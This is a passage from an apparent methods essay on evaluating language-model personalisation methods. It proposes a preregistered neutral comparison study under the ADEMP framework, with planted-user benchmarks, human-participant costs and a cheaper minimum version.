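With 30 methods, researchers could rule out a weak relationship. But the calculation assumes the methods are independent, so 30 minor variants of PAL would provide much less information than 30 different designs.

A stronger evaluation would also compare each method with its own pooled version, such as PAL with one prototype, to separate personalisation from general quality. Subtracting the same pooled score from every method's score wouldn't help, because their ranking would stay the same.

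The evaluation should be a neutral comparison study, which the statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix and others have long called for. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* defines these as studies that evaluate existing methods without proposing a new one. A neutral team would give every method the same language model, data and amount of tuning.

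The team should also register its plan before it sees any results. Morris and colleagues' ADEMP protocol provides a structure for planning simulation studies, and Schreck and colleagues recommend its use. Its five letters stand for the decisions that researchers have to make:

| Element | Meaning | In this study |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The question | Do gains on planted users predict gains with real people? |
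| Data-generating mechanisms | How the data arise | Easy, noisy and wrong-model planting, and choices by new participants |
| Estimands | The quantities to estimate | Each method's gain over its own pooled version, and the correlation between planted and real gains |
| Methods | What the study compares | 30 methods, with settings fixed in advance |
| Performance measures | How to judge the results | The rank correlation with its interval, and the error in predicting real gains from planted ones |

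An evaluation that included several kinds of planted structure would show which kind best predicts real gains. If benchmarks whose users follow the planted pattern 70% of the time predicted those gains better than those whose users always follow it, benchmark designers would have a strong reason to change their designs.

About 600 participants could supply the real scores. Each would judge 20 comparisons to serve as their history, plus 40 new pairs. Every method could use the same histories, and each would be compared directly with its pooled version about 800 times. At a minute per comparison and $14 an hour, this would cost $8,400.

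With 800 choices per method, each score would still have a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the methods' true scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.75. The plan should therefore correct for noise in the human scores or include more participants.

### A minimum version

Few research groups could run all of this for every new method, and they don't need to. The predictive-validity study judges the benchmarks, so the field needs it only occasionally. A minimum version for a single method would consist of:

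- random picks and shuffled users, with 19 shuffles of each
- planted groups at 60, 70, 80 and 100% adherence, plus one population with continuous tastes
- injected gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points in an existing public dataset
- a pooled model with the same data and language model, tested on new users from that dataset
- 50 people who judge the same 20 comparisons on two occasions, using responses like those in the dataset

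Paying participants at the same rate would cost about $470, and they would supply 1,000 repeats for estimating the ceiling. Computing is also cheap for a method that works on stored embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on graphics processors for their whole project, and the 301 fits behind their results took about 15 hours on ordinary processors. Methods that train a language model for every run would cost far more, but their developers could use a smaller model for the planted tests.

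A group that can't pay participants could still run the first four tests. It would have to report its gain on real data in points, not as a share of the possible improvement, and it couldn't claim that people prefer the personalised responses.
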